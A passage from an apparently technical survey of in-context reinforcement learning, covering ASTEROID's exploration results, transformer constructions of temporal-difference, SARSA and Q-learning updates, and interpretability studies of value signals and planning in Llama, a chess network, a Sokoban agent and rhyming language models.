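Poddar and colleagues tested ASTEROID in eleven environments, including grids, mazes, a simulated household and robot arms with limited sensing. With the same number of attempts, it earned about twice the reward of the other methods. On the robot tasks, it needed up to about 100 times fewer training steps than reinforcement learning.

The comparison with DPT supports the argument about coverage. When a simulated four-legged robot had to find a hidden goal, ASTEROID usually succeeded and DPT almost never did, although DPT had at least as much training data. Random leg movements rarely take the robot anywhere informative. In another task, a robot arm had to pick up a cube using only touch and its memory of its last actions. ASTEROID succeeded about 92% of the time and plain imitation about 48%.

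Performance fell when the goals lay outside the training family. In a navigation task with training goals at a distance of 0.7 from the start, ASTEROID earned 99% of the possible reward at that distance, but only 41% at a distance of 1.0.

Poddar and colleagues also compared ASTEROID with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, on finding a peg and inserting it into a hole. Opus first worked as a coding agent with access to the simulator and the expert. It collected three demonstrations, trained a vision model and tuned its own prompt. During the test, it looked at the camera images, wrote a short program for the next part of the task, and looked again after the program ran. Opus almost never succeeded when it had to output movements directly.

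| Approximate success rate | Full view | Wrist camera only |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 90% (the expert) | 78% (ASTEROID) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 writing programs | 65% | 50% |

The result shows that a small specialised network can beat this use of a frontier model on a task the network was trained for. The table does not support Poddar and colleagues' further conclusion that frontier models cannot explore using their context. When Opus could see everything and had no need to explore, it was already 25 points behind the expert. Restricting its view lowered its score by 15 points, compared with a gap of 12 between the expert and ASTEROID, so most of Opus's deficit probably comes from difficulty controlling the arm.

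The test also covers only one model, one task and one way of connecting the model to a robot. ASTEROID had learned from about 16,000 trajectories of this task. GPT-6 Astra did explore unfamiliar games efficiently on ARC-AGI-3, where the controls are button presses.

### Inference about the task and planning

DPT and ASTEROID explore as a by-product of inference. The model infers which tasks are still possible and takes the action an expert would take in one of them. If it picks the wrong task, the failure provides information, but the model did not choose the action to gain that information.

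Suppose an agent can try one of ten doors or read a note that identifies the right one. Reading the note takes one attempt, so an agent that plans its exploration reads it first and always succeeds on the second attempt, while posterior sampling needs 5.5 attempts on average. The expert already knows the answer and never reads the note, so the ideal imitator never reads it either. A DPT trained on random contexts could use the note if its context showed someone reading it, but it would not choose to read the note itself. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that the student cannot learn to gather information in ways the expert never does. RL² could in principle learn to read the note, because doing so raises the total reward over several episodes.

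The model might still plan in a narrower sense, by computing a route to the goal it has guessed. In most of these navigation tasks, the expert is a program that finds the shortest path, so the expert did the planning before or during training. A simple rule is enough in an empty room. But a network cannot store a route for every maze a program can generate, so in ASTEROID's maze task it has to work out some moves from what it has seen. Even there, a rule of heading for unexplored corridors might be enough, and the success rate alone cannot distinguish this from computing a route.

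## Reinforcement learning updates inside a forward pass

Some theorists start with a textbook learning rule, work out attention weights that carry it out exactly, and check whether training produces similar weights, rather than inferring an algorithm from a network's success rate. Lin, Bai and Mei constructed transformers that approximate standard decision-making algorithms. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) object that this construction is too complicated and that there is no evidence that training could produce it. Their own construction is simple enough to compare with trained weights entry by entry.

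### One temporal-difference update per layer

The task in this construction is to estimate the value of a state under a fixed policy, given a record of that policy's steps. A feature vector φ(s), a short list of numbers, describes each state, and the estimated value is the weighted sum w · φ(s). The temporal-difference rule then changes the weights w instead of a table entry:

w ← w + α(r + γ w · φ(s′) − w · φ(s)) φ(s)

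Here α is the step size, and the bracketed term is the temporal-difference error. A batch update averages this change over every transition in the record.

The prompt is a matrix with one column per transition, and each of these columns contains φ(s), γφ(s′) and the reward. A final column contains the features of the state to evaluate. The network uses linear attention, which uses the raw match scores as attention weights, without a softmax.

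The calculation starts from w = 0, so the error of each transition is its reward, which is the bottom entry of its column. Each layer compares the features of different columns and changes the bottom entries to the errors that remain after one more batch update. The bottom entry of the final column always equals minus the current value estimate. After L layers, the network has performed L batch updates, although the weights w never appear explicitly in the matrix.

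The number of layers therefore limits how many future steps the estimate can take into account. If every state has its own feature, a reward more than L steps away cannot affect the result. For example, if every step earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.9 and each update fully replaces the old estimate, the true value is 10, but 15 layers give only 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁵) ≈ 7.9.

Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer version on 4,000 random variants of Boyan's chain, a small standard test task. The layers shared the same weights, all of which were trainable, and the only training objective was accurate value estimation. The learned matrices, averaged over 30 runs, closely matched the construction up to a scaling factor. The same architecture can also implement the residual gradient rule, but training did not produce it. The temporal-difference weights did not appear when the transition probabilities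 or the features were the same in every task, probably because the network could then rely on something simpler.

Unlike the experiment, the accompanying proof covers only a single layer, which performs just the first update. Since w starts at 0, this update doesn't use an estimate for the next state, and the output is an average of past rewards weighted by the similarity of their features. Wang and colleagues proved that once the weights belong to a certain family, which includes the right ones, the expected training updates keep them there, but they left open whether training reaches that family.

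### The SARSA update in one layer

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, moved from evaluating a fixed policy to improving one. Their first example is SARSA, which applies temporal-difference learning to Q-values. Its name lists what each update uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action. The estimated Q-value is w · φ(s, a), and the update is

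δ = r + γ w · φ(s′, a′) − w · φ(s, a)

w ← w + α δ φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action the agent actually took next.

Suppose two state-action pairs have one-hot features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each has its own weight. The agent goes from the first pair to the second and receives a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9, α be 0.1 and the current weights be (0, 0.5). The error is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 1.45, so the first weight rises by 0.1 × 1.45 and the new weights are (0.145, 0.5).

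To perform the same update with attention, Liang and Lai put the transition in one column of the prompt matrix H and the current weights in another.

| Rows | Contents | Transition column | Weight column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | features of the current pair | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 3–4 | features of the next pair, times γ | 0, 0.9 | 0, 0 |
| 5 | reward | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | the constant 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7–8 | current weights w | 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 |

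The layer computes

H_out = H + (1/n)(VH)(HᵀPH)

where n is the number of transitions. The matrix P combines the usual query and key matrices, so HᵀPH contains the match score for every pair of columns. VH contains the value vectors that attention passes between columns.

In this example P and V are 8 × 8 matrices, and the simplest solution needs only seven nonzero entries out of 128. Five are in P. They multiply the current features by −w, the next features by w and the reward by 1. The other two are in V, and they copy the current features, multiplied by the step size, into the weight rows. The calculation then runs as follows:

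1. P turns the weight column into (0, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 0, 0, 0).
2. The match score with the transition column is 1 × 0 + 0 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 1.45, which is exactly the temporal-difference error.
3. V turns the transition column into a value vector with (0.1, 0) in the weight rows.
4. Attention multiplies this vector by the score, which gives (0.145, 0), and adds it to the weight column. Its last two entries become (0.145, 0.5).

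With several transitions, the layer computes all the errors from the old weights and averages the changes. Suppose the record also contains a step from the second pair back to the first, with a reward of 0. Its error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the new weights are (0.0725, 0.475).

### Where the policy improves

The layer outputs new weights, and an outer program uses them to calculate Q-values and choose actions. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but acts at random 10% of the time. After 20 steps, it builds a new prompt from the new transitions and the latest weights. In SARSA, the greedy choice that improves the policy therefore happens in ordinary code, much as it does in In-Context Policy Iteration.

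Actor-critic methods bring more of the improvement into the network. The critic estimates state values, and the actor is a policy with its own weights λ, which gives action a a probability proportional to exp(λ · φ(s, a)). When an action turns out better than the critic expected, the error is positive and the actor makes that action more likely. The change to λ is the error times the step size times

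g(s, a) = φ(s, a) − Σ_b π(b | s) φ(s, b)

which is the direction that raises the probability of a fastest.

Suppose a state has two equally likely actions with one-hot features. For the first action, g is (0.5, −0.5). With an error of 1.45 and a step size of 0.1, λ changes by (0.0725, −0.0725), and the probability of the first action rises from 50% to 53.6%.

Liang and Lai proved that one attention layer can update the actor and the critic together. The match score is again the error, and the value vector now contains the changes for both sets of weights. However, the prompt must include g, which the outer program calculates beforehand from the current policy. When Liang and Lai replaced g with the features of the chosen action, the trained network still learned the critic's update but not the actor's. Its average return stayed at about 0.31, compared with 0.39 for exact actor-critic. The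 chosen action's features are not enough to calculate g, which depends on the features of all the available actions.

Q-learning requires the network to compare actions, because its update uses the next action with the highest Q-value instead of the one the agent took. This lets it learn a good policy from a record of bad behaviour. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) builds this update from two layers. The first uses softmax attention to average the features of the possible next actions, weighting each in proportion to exp(Q/τ). The second uses linear attention to update the value weights.

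A lower temperature τ brings the average closer to the maximum. If the two actions available in the next state are worth 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.446 with τ = 0.2 and 0.496 with τ = 0.05. Q-learning would use 0.5, and SARSA would use 0.3 if the agent took the worse action.

The table shows how each version divides the work.

| Job | SARSA | Actor-critic | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the features and lay out the prompt | outer program | outer program | outer program |
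| Compute the errors and update the value weights | network | network | network |
| Compare the possible next actions | not part of the update | not part of the update | network |
| Improve the policy that acts | outer program | network, given g | outer program |
| Act and collect new data | outer program | outer program | outer program |

In the Q-learning version, the outer program also lists the features of every possible next action, and a fixed mask matches these actions to their transitions, so the network doesn't have to work out which actions were available.

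### Results on random tasks

Liang and Lai trained their networks on small tasks with nine states and four actions, drawing new random transition probabilities, rewards and features for each task. The networks learned to imitate the exact SARSA or actor-critic update. Liang and Lai then tested them on 100 new tasks, feeding each network's output back in as the new weights after every 20 steps. The table shows the average return at the end.

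| Training tasks | SARSA network | Actor-critic network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Exact update rule | 0.42 | 0.39 |

After 5,000 training tasks, the relevant parts of the learned matrices matched the constructions almost perfectly, apart from scaling. After 10,000 training tasks, they also closely matched the constructions in a version of MountainCar, which has continuous positions and speeds.

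Even the exact rules did not quite reach the return of the best possible policy. Slow or noisy learning is a more likely cause than the limits of a linear value function, which Liang and Lai blame. Each task has 36 state-action pairs and 36 random features, which are almost certainly enough to represent any set of Q-values.

They also tested the SARSA network on a 3 × 3 grid where the agent has to walk around a cliff. The network had never seen a grid, and the discount factor was 1 instead of the 0.5 used in training. After 100 updates, its policy reached the goal in 4.56 steps on average, the same as ordinary SARSA. The best possible average was 4.50, and random moves averaged 52.84.

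The Algorithm Distillation experiments did not show this kind of transfer. A network that has learned the update rule itself doesn't need to recognise the task, but it learns no faster than SARSA. Here it took 2,000 steps to learn a route across nine squares.

For Q-learning, Mo and colleagues trained a network on 46.4 million similar random tasks. It chose the same next action as exact Q-learning almost every time, and its returns on new tasks were close to those of the softened rule it had imitated.

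### Softmax attention

In the SARSA construction, the attention weight is the temporal-difference error, which can be negative or larger than 1. This is a problem in practical language models because they use softmax attention, whose weights are always positive and add up to 1.

This limitation showed clearly when Liang and Lai trained other kinds of attention on the same SARSA task. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

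| Attention | Average return after 5,000 training tasks |
|---|---|
| Linear, one head | 0.404 |
| ReLU, one head | 0.219 |
| ReLU, two heads | 0.402 |
| Softmax, one head | 0.110 |
| Softmax, two heads | 0.136 |
| Exact SARSA | 0.403 |

Two ReLU heads succeed because one can handle positive errors and the other negative ones. Softmax fails, which shows that training on a teacher's exact updates may not work if the architecture cannot represent them.

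*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by putting the error in the value vector and using softmax weights only to measure how similar two states are. Each layer changes the estimated value of a state by a weighted average of the errors in the record, with more weight on errors from similar states. Before the next layer, a fixed operation moves each new estimate one column back, so that the previous transition can use it as the value of its next state.

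They proved that the estimates approach the true values as the network gets deeper and the record gets longer, but only if each state gives more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention to its own transitions. With γ = 0.9, this is over 95%, so the network can hardly generalise between similar states. In their experiments, training on 3,000 random versions of Boyan's chain produced the predicted signs in the value matrix, with positive signs for the reward and the next state's value and a negative sign for the current state's value. However, they reported the point in training when the match was best. The proof and experiments cover only the evaluation of a fixed policy.

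### Repeating the update in a chain of thought

A one-layer network can perform more updates if it writes its results to the prompt and reads them back. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same layer as Liang and Lai, but to evaluate a fixed policy. After each forward pass, the program adds the new weights to the prompt as an extra column, and the next pass starts from them. These columns of numbers, rather than sentences, make up the chain of thought, and each is the result of one batch temporal-difference update on the same record.

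After one update on the earlier transition, the first weight is 0.145 and the error has fallen from 1.45 to 1.305. Each further update reduces the error by 10%, so the first weight approaches 1.45. The second weight stays at 0.5 however many updates follow, because the record contains no transition that starts from the second pair. If 0.5 is wrong, further updates cannot correct it or the estimate that depends on it.

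Xie and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. The error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step until it reaches a floor that depends on the amount of data. Their bound on this floor roughly halves when the record is twice as long. They also trained a network on 5,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, with 16 written steps per task and every weight free to change. The learned matrices closely resembled those in the construction.

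When a network reuses a whole record in this way, model-free learning becomes harder to distinguish from using a world model. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) studies batch updates in which every state has its own value. The results of these updates depend only on the transition frequencies and average rewards in the record, which together form a simple world model. Repeating the updates therefore evaluates the policy in that model.

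The network also doesn't need to keep the whole record. For 2,000 transitions between 24 states, the layout used by Wang and colleagues takes 383 KiB of memory. Zhao and colleagues built an attention network that compresses the record to about 2.5 KiB and still reproduces the first 30 updates exactly.

Planning requires comparing alternatives, so evaluating one policy is not planning. But repeating the Q-learning update on a fixed record would, given enough updates and some data on every action, find the best policy for the world model implied by the record. A network that did this before acting would be planning, but Mo and colleagues construct only one update per forward pass.

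Batch updates do not favour recent rewards, so such a network could still fail the corridor test for much the same reason as In-Context Policy Iteration. If the record contained nine rewards of 6 and one of 2, the average would be 5.6, so going right from A would still look better than going left.

### What the proofs establish about training

Liang and Lai proved that suitable weights exist for SARSA and actor-critic, and that training on a teacher's updates converges to such weights if it starts close enough to them. The theorem covers convergence to a family of equivalent weights, since multiplying P by a number and dividing V by the same number changes nothing. It assumes idealised training with infinitely small steps.

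The theorem requires enough variety in the training data. For example, if every prompt contained the same weights w, the network could not learn how its output should depend on them. Liang and Lai estimated the relevant quantities for their random tasks and found that the conditions held.

Their experiments started from small random values rather than near a solution, so training can succeed in cases the theorem doesn't cover. However, before training, the researchers set to 0 all the parts of the matrices that the solution doesn't need, and they stayed at 0. The experiments by Wang and colleagues and the chain-of-thought experiments are better evidence that training can find the structure, because every weight was free to change.

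Mo and colleagues proved a similar local result for Q-learning with ordinary gradient steps in a reduced version of the network. The result shows that a sharper choice between actions is harder to learn. When the temperature τ is low, the worst-case number of training steps needed grows as 1/τ⁵, so halving τ multiplies it by about 32. In the experiments, networks trained at low temperatures also learned a less sharp choice than they should have.

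Other proofs concern models trained to estimate values accurately rather than to imitate a teacher's updates. As Xie and colleagues describe it, *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* proved that the temporal-difference weights are a global minimiser of such a training loss, so no other weights achieve a lower one. That analysis assumed known transition probabilities, but the papers on chain of thought and softmax attention extend the result to sampled records, in the limit of many updates and, for softmax, long records. Other weights might achieve an equally low loss, however, and none of these proofs shows that training reaches the temporal-difference weights from an arbitrary start.

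None of these proofs shows that a language model trained on text contains any of these updates. Such a model receives words, not columns with separate places for features, rewards and current weights, so it would have to build an equivalent layout in its activations. It also learns to predict the next token rather than the output of a learning rule. Its many layers and feed-forward networks allow far more alternative computations than one or two attention layers do. The constructions still suggest what to look for inside a real model, such as a signal that behaves like the temporal-difference error.

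## Traces of planning and value learning inside trained networks

Researchers look for value estimates or plans in a trained network's activations, the vectors it produces for each token at each layer, and then test whether what they find affects the output.

### Reading and changing internal states

A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity, such as the value of the current state, from a network's activations. If it predicts well on new examples, the activations contain information about that quantity. But the activations also contain the input, so a powerful probe could compute the quantity itself. Careful researchers therefore train the same probe on a network with random weights and compare the results.

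Even an accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), probes on a small Llama model identified with 100% accuracy which task the examples in a prompt demonstrated. Overwriting the activations at one position never switched the task at any of the 28 layers. Overwriting the output positions of all the examples together, about 30% of the way through the network, switched it 96% of the time when the two tasks had compatible output formats. A probe can therefore read information at a position where changing it has no effect, and one failed intervention doesn't prove that the network never uses that information.

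Searching without a probe is hard because networks mix many concepts in the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It turns an activation vector h into a long list of features z, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from those features as ĥ. Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the features, which pushes the autoencoder to use few of them. A researcher can then check whether any single feature rises and falls with a quantity such as the temporal-difference error.

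Interventions test what the network does with the information. Ablation sets a feature or an attention weight to zero. Activation patching copies activations from a run on a slightly different input, and steering pushes activations in a chosen direction. A change in the direction the hypothesis predicts is much stronger evidence than a drop in performance alone, since damaging almost any important part of a network makes it worse. The effect can also depend on the context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), steering that normally made a model answer "yes" had the opposite effect on questions about chakras asked after a long conversation.

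### Temporal-difference errors in Llama

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for the temporal-difference error in Llama 3 70B, which was trained only to predict text. In their main task, the model chose left or right, saw an apple or an orange, then chose left or right again and received points. It played 100 games of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each game. It scored well above chance and often found the best route.

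The first choice never earns points directly, so a short-sighted learner (γ = 0) would never come to prefer either first move. Q-learning matched Llama's choices better than this learner did, with a misfit of 2,729 against 2,864. The gap is under 5% but statistically significant. A model that merely repeats frequent choices fitted worse than chance.

One autoencoder feature, in block 34 of 80, had a correlation of 0.58 with the error, accounting for about a third of the error's variation. Demircan and colleagues had some freedom in finding this match, because they searched all the blocks and chose to average the error over the last four transitions because that fitted well. Setting the feature to zero before each choice lowered the model's scores and made its choices less like those of Q-learning. Multiplying it by −10 weakened the traces of Q-values and errors in later blocks.

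This shows that the feature matters for the task, but not that it works as an error signal. If it were an error signal, raising it after a move to the left should make the model go left more often later, and lowering it should do the reverse. The control was also rather weak, because it removed the feature least correlated with the error, which may have had little to do with the task.

Q-learning fitted Llama's choices better than a simpler rule, which was to repeat the actions from its best episode. The two explanations were hard to tell apart on a 5 × 5 grid where Llama had to predict another agent's moves, so Demircan and colleagues added a 7 × 7 grid with random starting squares. On the larger grid, the simpler rule predicted the moves at close to chance, while Llama still learned to predict them.

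That rules out copying the best episode, but not every alternative to temporal-difference learning. The prompt gave each position as coordinates, and a model that can use coordinates can head for a known goal from any square. Every step on the grid subtracted a point, so Q-values depend largely on the distance to the goal, and a feature that encodes distance would correlate with them.

Demircan and colleagues also did not fit a planner to Llama's choices. As long as the rules stay fixed, a planner and a Q-learner end up with the same values. When a reward changes, as in the corridor test, only the planner revises its first move at once. Llama also played versions in which the rewards or transitions changed halfway, and the feature's activation jumped at the unexpected outcomes. But the researchers used these games to train and illustrate the autoencoders, not to compare the model's first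 move after a change with a planner's.

In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk among 15 words, arranged in three groups, and predicted the next word. Its features matched the successor representation, which records how often each state is likely to come up in future, better than they matched a table of one-step transitions (correlations of 0.62 and 0.49). Temporal-difference learning can build the successor representation, but so can chaining together the one-step transitions. Removing the feature that best matched the temporal-difference error cut the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% (the maximum possible was 25%). But that feature might match the error only because it recognises the current word, since the error for a given word includes a 1 whenever that word is the current one.

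Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B played the two-step game worse than Llama, but their features correlated with the errors about as strongly.

### Estimates of success in mathematical reasoning

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for values in models solving mathematics problems. The state is the text so far, and its value is the chance that the final answer will be correct. They estimated this chance by having the model finish the solution several times from each point. The temporal-difference error is the change in that chance from one paragraph to the next. The values come from training, not from rewards in the context, but the work is relevant to whether language models keep track of value at all.

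Probes could predict values or errors from less than 1% of the numbers in a layer. Xu and colleagues set the most important 1% to zero in four early layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one layer at a time, and accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. When they zeroed a random 1% instead, accuracy was 74.6%. Zeroing the most important 1% barely changed factual recall in the one layer where they tested it.

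The size of the drop is a reason for doubt. A model that lost only its estimate of how well it was doing should still be able to do algebra, yet accuracy fell to 1.2% in one layer. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say the chosen numbers may overlap with those that are unusually large in general. The predictions made before the model began to write were also only modestly accurate. They averaged 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while predictions based on question length alone scored 0.62.

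When a program used the error probe to pick the best of four candidate continuations at each paragraph, average accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random picks. The information the probe extracts is therefore good enough to guide a search. But because the program compared the candidates, the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses this information when writing unaided.

### A navigator that prepares its memories

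Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained and studied a much smaller network, a three-layer transformer, for in-context reinforcement learning. Like a Decision-Pretrained Transformer, it learned to predict the best action from a record of exploration. Some tasks took place on an open 5 × 5 grid and others in branching mazes. Each environment represented its places by new random vectors, so the network couldn't recognise places from training.

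On the grid, the network performed almost optimally after encountering the reward only once. When the record contained only a roundabout route, the network took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves.

A probe could accurately read the value of each grid square, as expected if the network had learned values, but it was more accurate when Fang and Rajan redefined value by straight-line distance to the goal. Probes could also read position and the angle to the goal by the second layer, and blocking attention to memories near the current square or the goal disrupted that layer's computation. Fang and Rajan conclude that the network places its memories on an internal map, computes the direction of the goal, and moves that way. It can therefore choose moves by comparing directions, without working out what each move leads to. This method works well on an open grid but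 would fail if a wall blocked the way.

The test maze has 127 places, and the best move is back towards the root at all but the six on the path from the root to the reward. The network goes back by default, so it has to recognise those six. Values were readable only within two or three steps of the reward, which is not far enough to guide the network through the maze.

Fang and Rajan also tested whether the network plans a path at the moment of decision. It chose correctly even when they stopped it from attending to memories of the places between its position and the goal. In the last layer, memories of the current place were enough. Beyond the original experience, these memories held information from which a probe could decode whether a step lay on the crucial path. This information became decodable first near the two ends of the path and later in the middle. The network had apparently connected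 the steps while processing the record, before it reached the token for its current position.

Fang and Rajan classify this as neither standard model-free learning nor model-based planning. Their test for planning is strict, though, because it requires the network to retrieve the route at decision time. Working out in advance which steps lead to the reward also computes consequences, much as policy iteration chooses an action for every state before the agent moves. The network doesn't seem to weigh one outcome against another, but the maze had only one reward, so the task didn't require it.

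Some of the evidence for the marks on the memories is causal, since the agent made worse choices when the last layer could attend only to off-path memories of the current place. A more direct test would be to move a mark to another branch and check whether the agent follows it.

### Look-ahead in a chess transformer

Chess provides better evidence that a transformer uses the consequences of a move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with tree search, but they switched the search off, so the network had to choose a move in one forward pass through its 15 layers. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can test what information it stores about a particular square.

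"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" studies Leela Chess Zero on 22,500 puzzles, chosen from 900,000, that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should already be using information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

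For activation patching, they made a small change to the board that changed the network's preferred move a lot but the weaker network's hardly at all. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the normal one. The table gives the effects of this and related interventions on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of the correct first move. A fall of 1.88 lowers a probability of 50% to 13%.

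| Intervention | Fall in log-odds of the correct first move |
|---|---|
| Patch the square of the follow-up move (h4 in the example), layer 10 | 1.88 on average |
| Patch whichever unrelated square matters most, layer 10 | 0.55 on average |
| Zero one attention weight linking the follow-up square to the first move's square | over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles |
| Block information about what the piece could do from the follow-up square | at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with longer solutions |

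The last and most informative intervention targets attention heads that link squares in the pattern of a particular piece's moves. For example, blocking the rook heads from reading h4 would hide what a rook could do there. After such interventions, the network rated the first move much lower, while blocking the heads of other pieces had little effect. This is the expected result if the network plans, because the first move's value depended on what would follow two moves later. A probe could also identify the follow-up square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

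These experiments followed a single line of play, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares several. They also chose positions where look-ahead was likely. In 83% of their puzzles, the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the full collection. The effects were weaker in the other 17% of their puzzles. The network may therefore have a mechanism specific to sacrifices rather than a general way of looking ahead.

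*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found similar variation. The attention head that mattered most for one pattern of moves mattered much less for others, and for some patterns no single head had a strong effect. Counting both players' moves, Cruz traced look-ahead to the fifth move and, more weakly, to the seventh. Patching the squares of the opponent's replies had little direct effect, although probes found information about those replies. The small effect doesn't necessarily mean that the look-ahead leaves them out because, as Jenner and colleagues note, hiding the opponent's best reply should not lower the network's evaluation of its own move.

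Cruz also used 609 puzzles to test for alternative lines. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the first move of another, so more than one candidate must be available inside the network. This is closer to evidence that the network compares lines than anything in the original study, but two separate pattern detectors would behave the same way, with the second determining the move once the first is disabled. Changing only the outcome of one line and checking whether the preference shifts would be a stronger test.

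### Correct moves that later layers reject

A network can compute a consequence without acting on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out which move the same chess network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. The network solved 23,601 difficult puzzles, but in another 8,648 of the same kind, an intermediate layer had the solution and the final output was a different move. Nearly half of these unplayed solutions led to checkmate.

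Some of these solutions may have appeared by luck, because intermediate layers tend to favour captures and checks. Over three quarters of the correct moves were captures, and a similar share gave check. But Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, ablation and probing experiments on these puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller causal effects. In 63.4% of cases, the solution remained until the last feed-forward step.

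The network usually replaced a sacrifice with a quiet move. Steering it away from safe play recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. But 87.3% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, so a push towards aggressive play would probably help a little even without look-ahead. The steering result therefore mainly explains why the network dropped the moves, not how it found them.

The network also has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97.0% of the rejected puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the one after the move the network chose, so a program that tried both moves and compared the estimates would have found the right one. The network's final choice is therefore far from a comparison of consequences. Look-ahead seems to be one of several influences on the move, and habits learned from ordinary games can outweigh it.

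### Plans in a Sokoban network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found more complete evidence of planning in an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent learned by ordinary model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a world model or a search program. The researchers used probes to find plans in its activations and watched these plans form. When they intervened on the plans, the agent's behavior changed.

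The agent also did better when it had extra computation before acting, and this benefit appeared in training at the same time as the plans. It built many parts of a plan in parallel, in a way that resembled bidirectional search, which works forwards from the present situation and backwards from the goal until the two meet. Such a search has to find which moves connect to the goal, so the agent does more than fix a goal early and head towards it. It doesn't need to estimate the reward from each complete plan, because any plan that solves the puzzle is good enough.

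The agent is a recurrent network, which limits what the result implies for transformers. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so one learned operation can keep extending a plan for as long as the network runs. A transformer's layers have different weights, so it would have to learn the operation separately in several layers to do the same in a forward pass. Rewards alone can produce a planner even when the training method contains no planning, and this point applies to transformers too.

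### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In the best-known claim about planning inside a language model, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme word before it writes the line that ends with it. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature led the model to write a line ending in "habit" instead.

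The intervention also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, as would be expected if the model were planning. But the experiment mainly shows that the model set a goal early. Two candidate words were active, and nothing indicates that the model worked out what line each would require and chose the better one. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that the original study found features for planned words in only about half of its poems.

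*What's the plan?* (2026) separates two requirements for claiming that a model plans a rhyme. At the end of the first line, the model must already represent the coming rhyme, and that representation must then influence the words leading up to it. The paper reports evidence of such planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced how open models complete couplets and suggests that many models plan for the rhyme only partway through a line. They begin the second line with little planning, and the rhyme doesn't influence its opening words. The couplet still rhymes because, around halfway through the second line, features that signal the line's approaching end become active. These features make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it has to match.

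This account also shows why probes cannot settle whether a model plans. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that probes predicted the rhyme much better from the last word of the first line and from the line break than from positions within the second line. A model that plans would produce this pattern, but so might one that leaves the rhyme sound at those earlier positions and uses it only when producing the rhyming word. However, the activity at the line break also changed distinctively from layer to layer, which suggests that more than storage happens there.

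*Planning or Improvisation?* tried to reproduce the Anthropic result on smaller open models. Across 444 pairs of rhymes and 8,640 generated lines, changing the activations at the line break did not change the rhyme. The changes almost completely controlled the next word, but their effect had vanished six words later, and a plan for the end of the line would have to last longer than that.

The failure has several possible explanations. The paper estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models it tested, so the smaller models may not plan. The plan could also be spread over several positions, and intervening only at the line break might miss it, as the single-position interventions on Llama did. Or the plan could take a form that the feature-finding tools don't detect. After criticism from reviewers, the paper changed its verdict on the original claim from "refuted"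 to "not recovered".

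## How the ability changes with model size

Models might be able to learn from their own attempts only above a certain size, or they might get gradually better at each of the skills involved as they get larger. These skills include predicting what an action will do, imitating good attempts, using rewards and exploring, and they may improve at different rates. Most comparisons are hard to interpret because developers usually change a model's training when they make it larger.

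### Five models in the same program

Brooks and colleagues ran In-Context Policy Iteration with five language models. The table combines the training data listed in their paper with the verdicts from their slides.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
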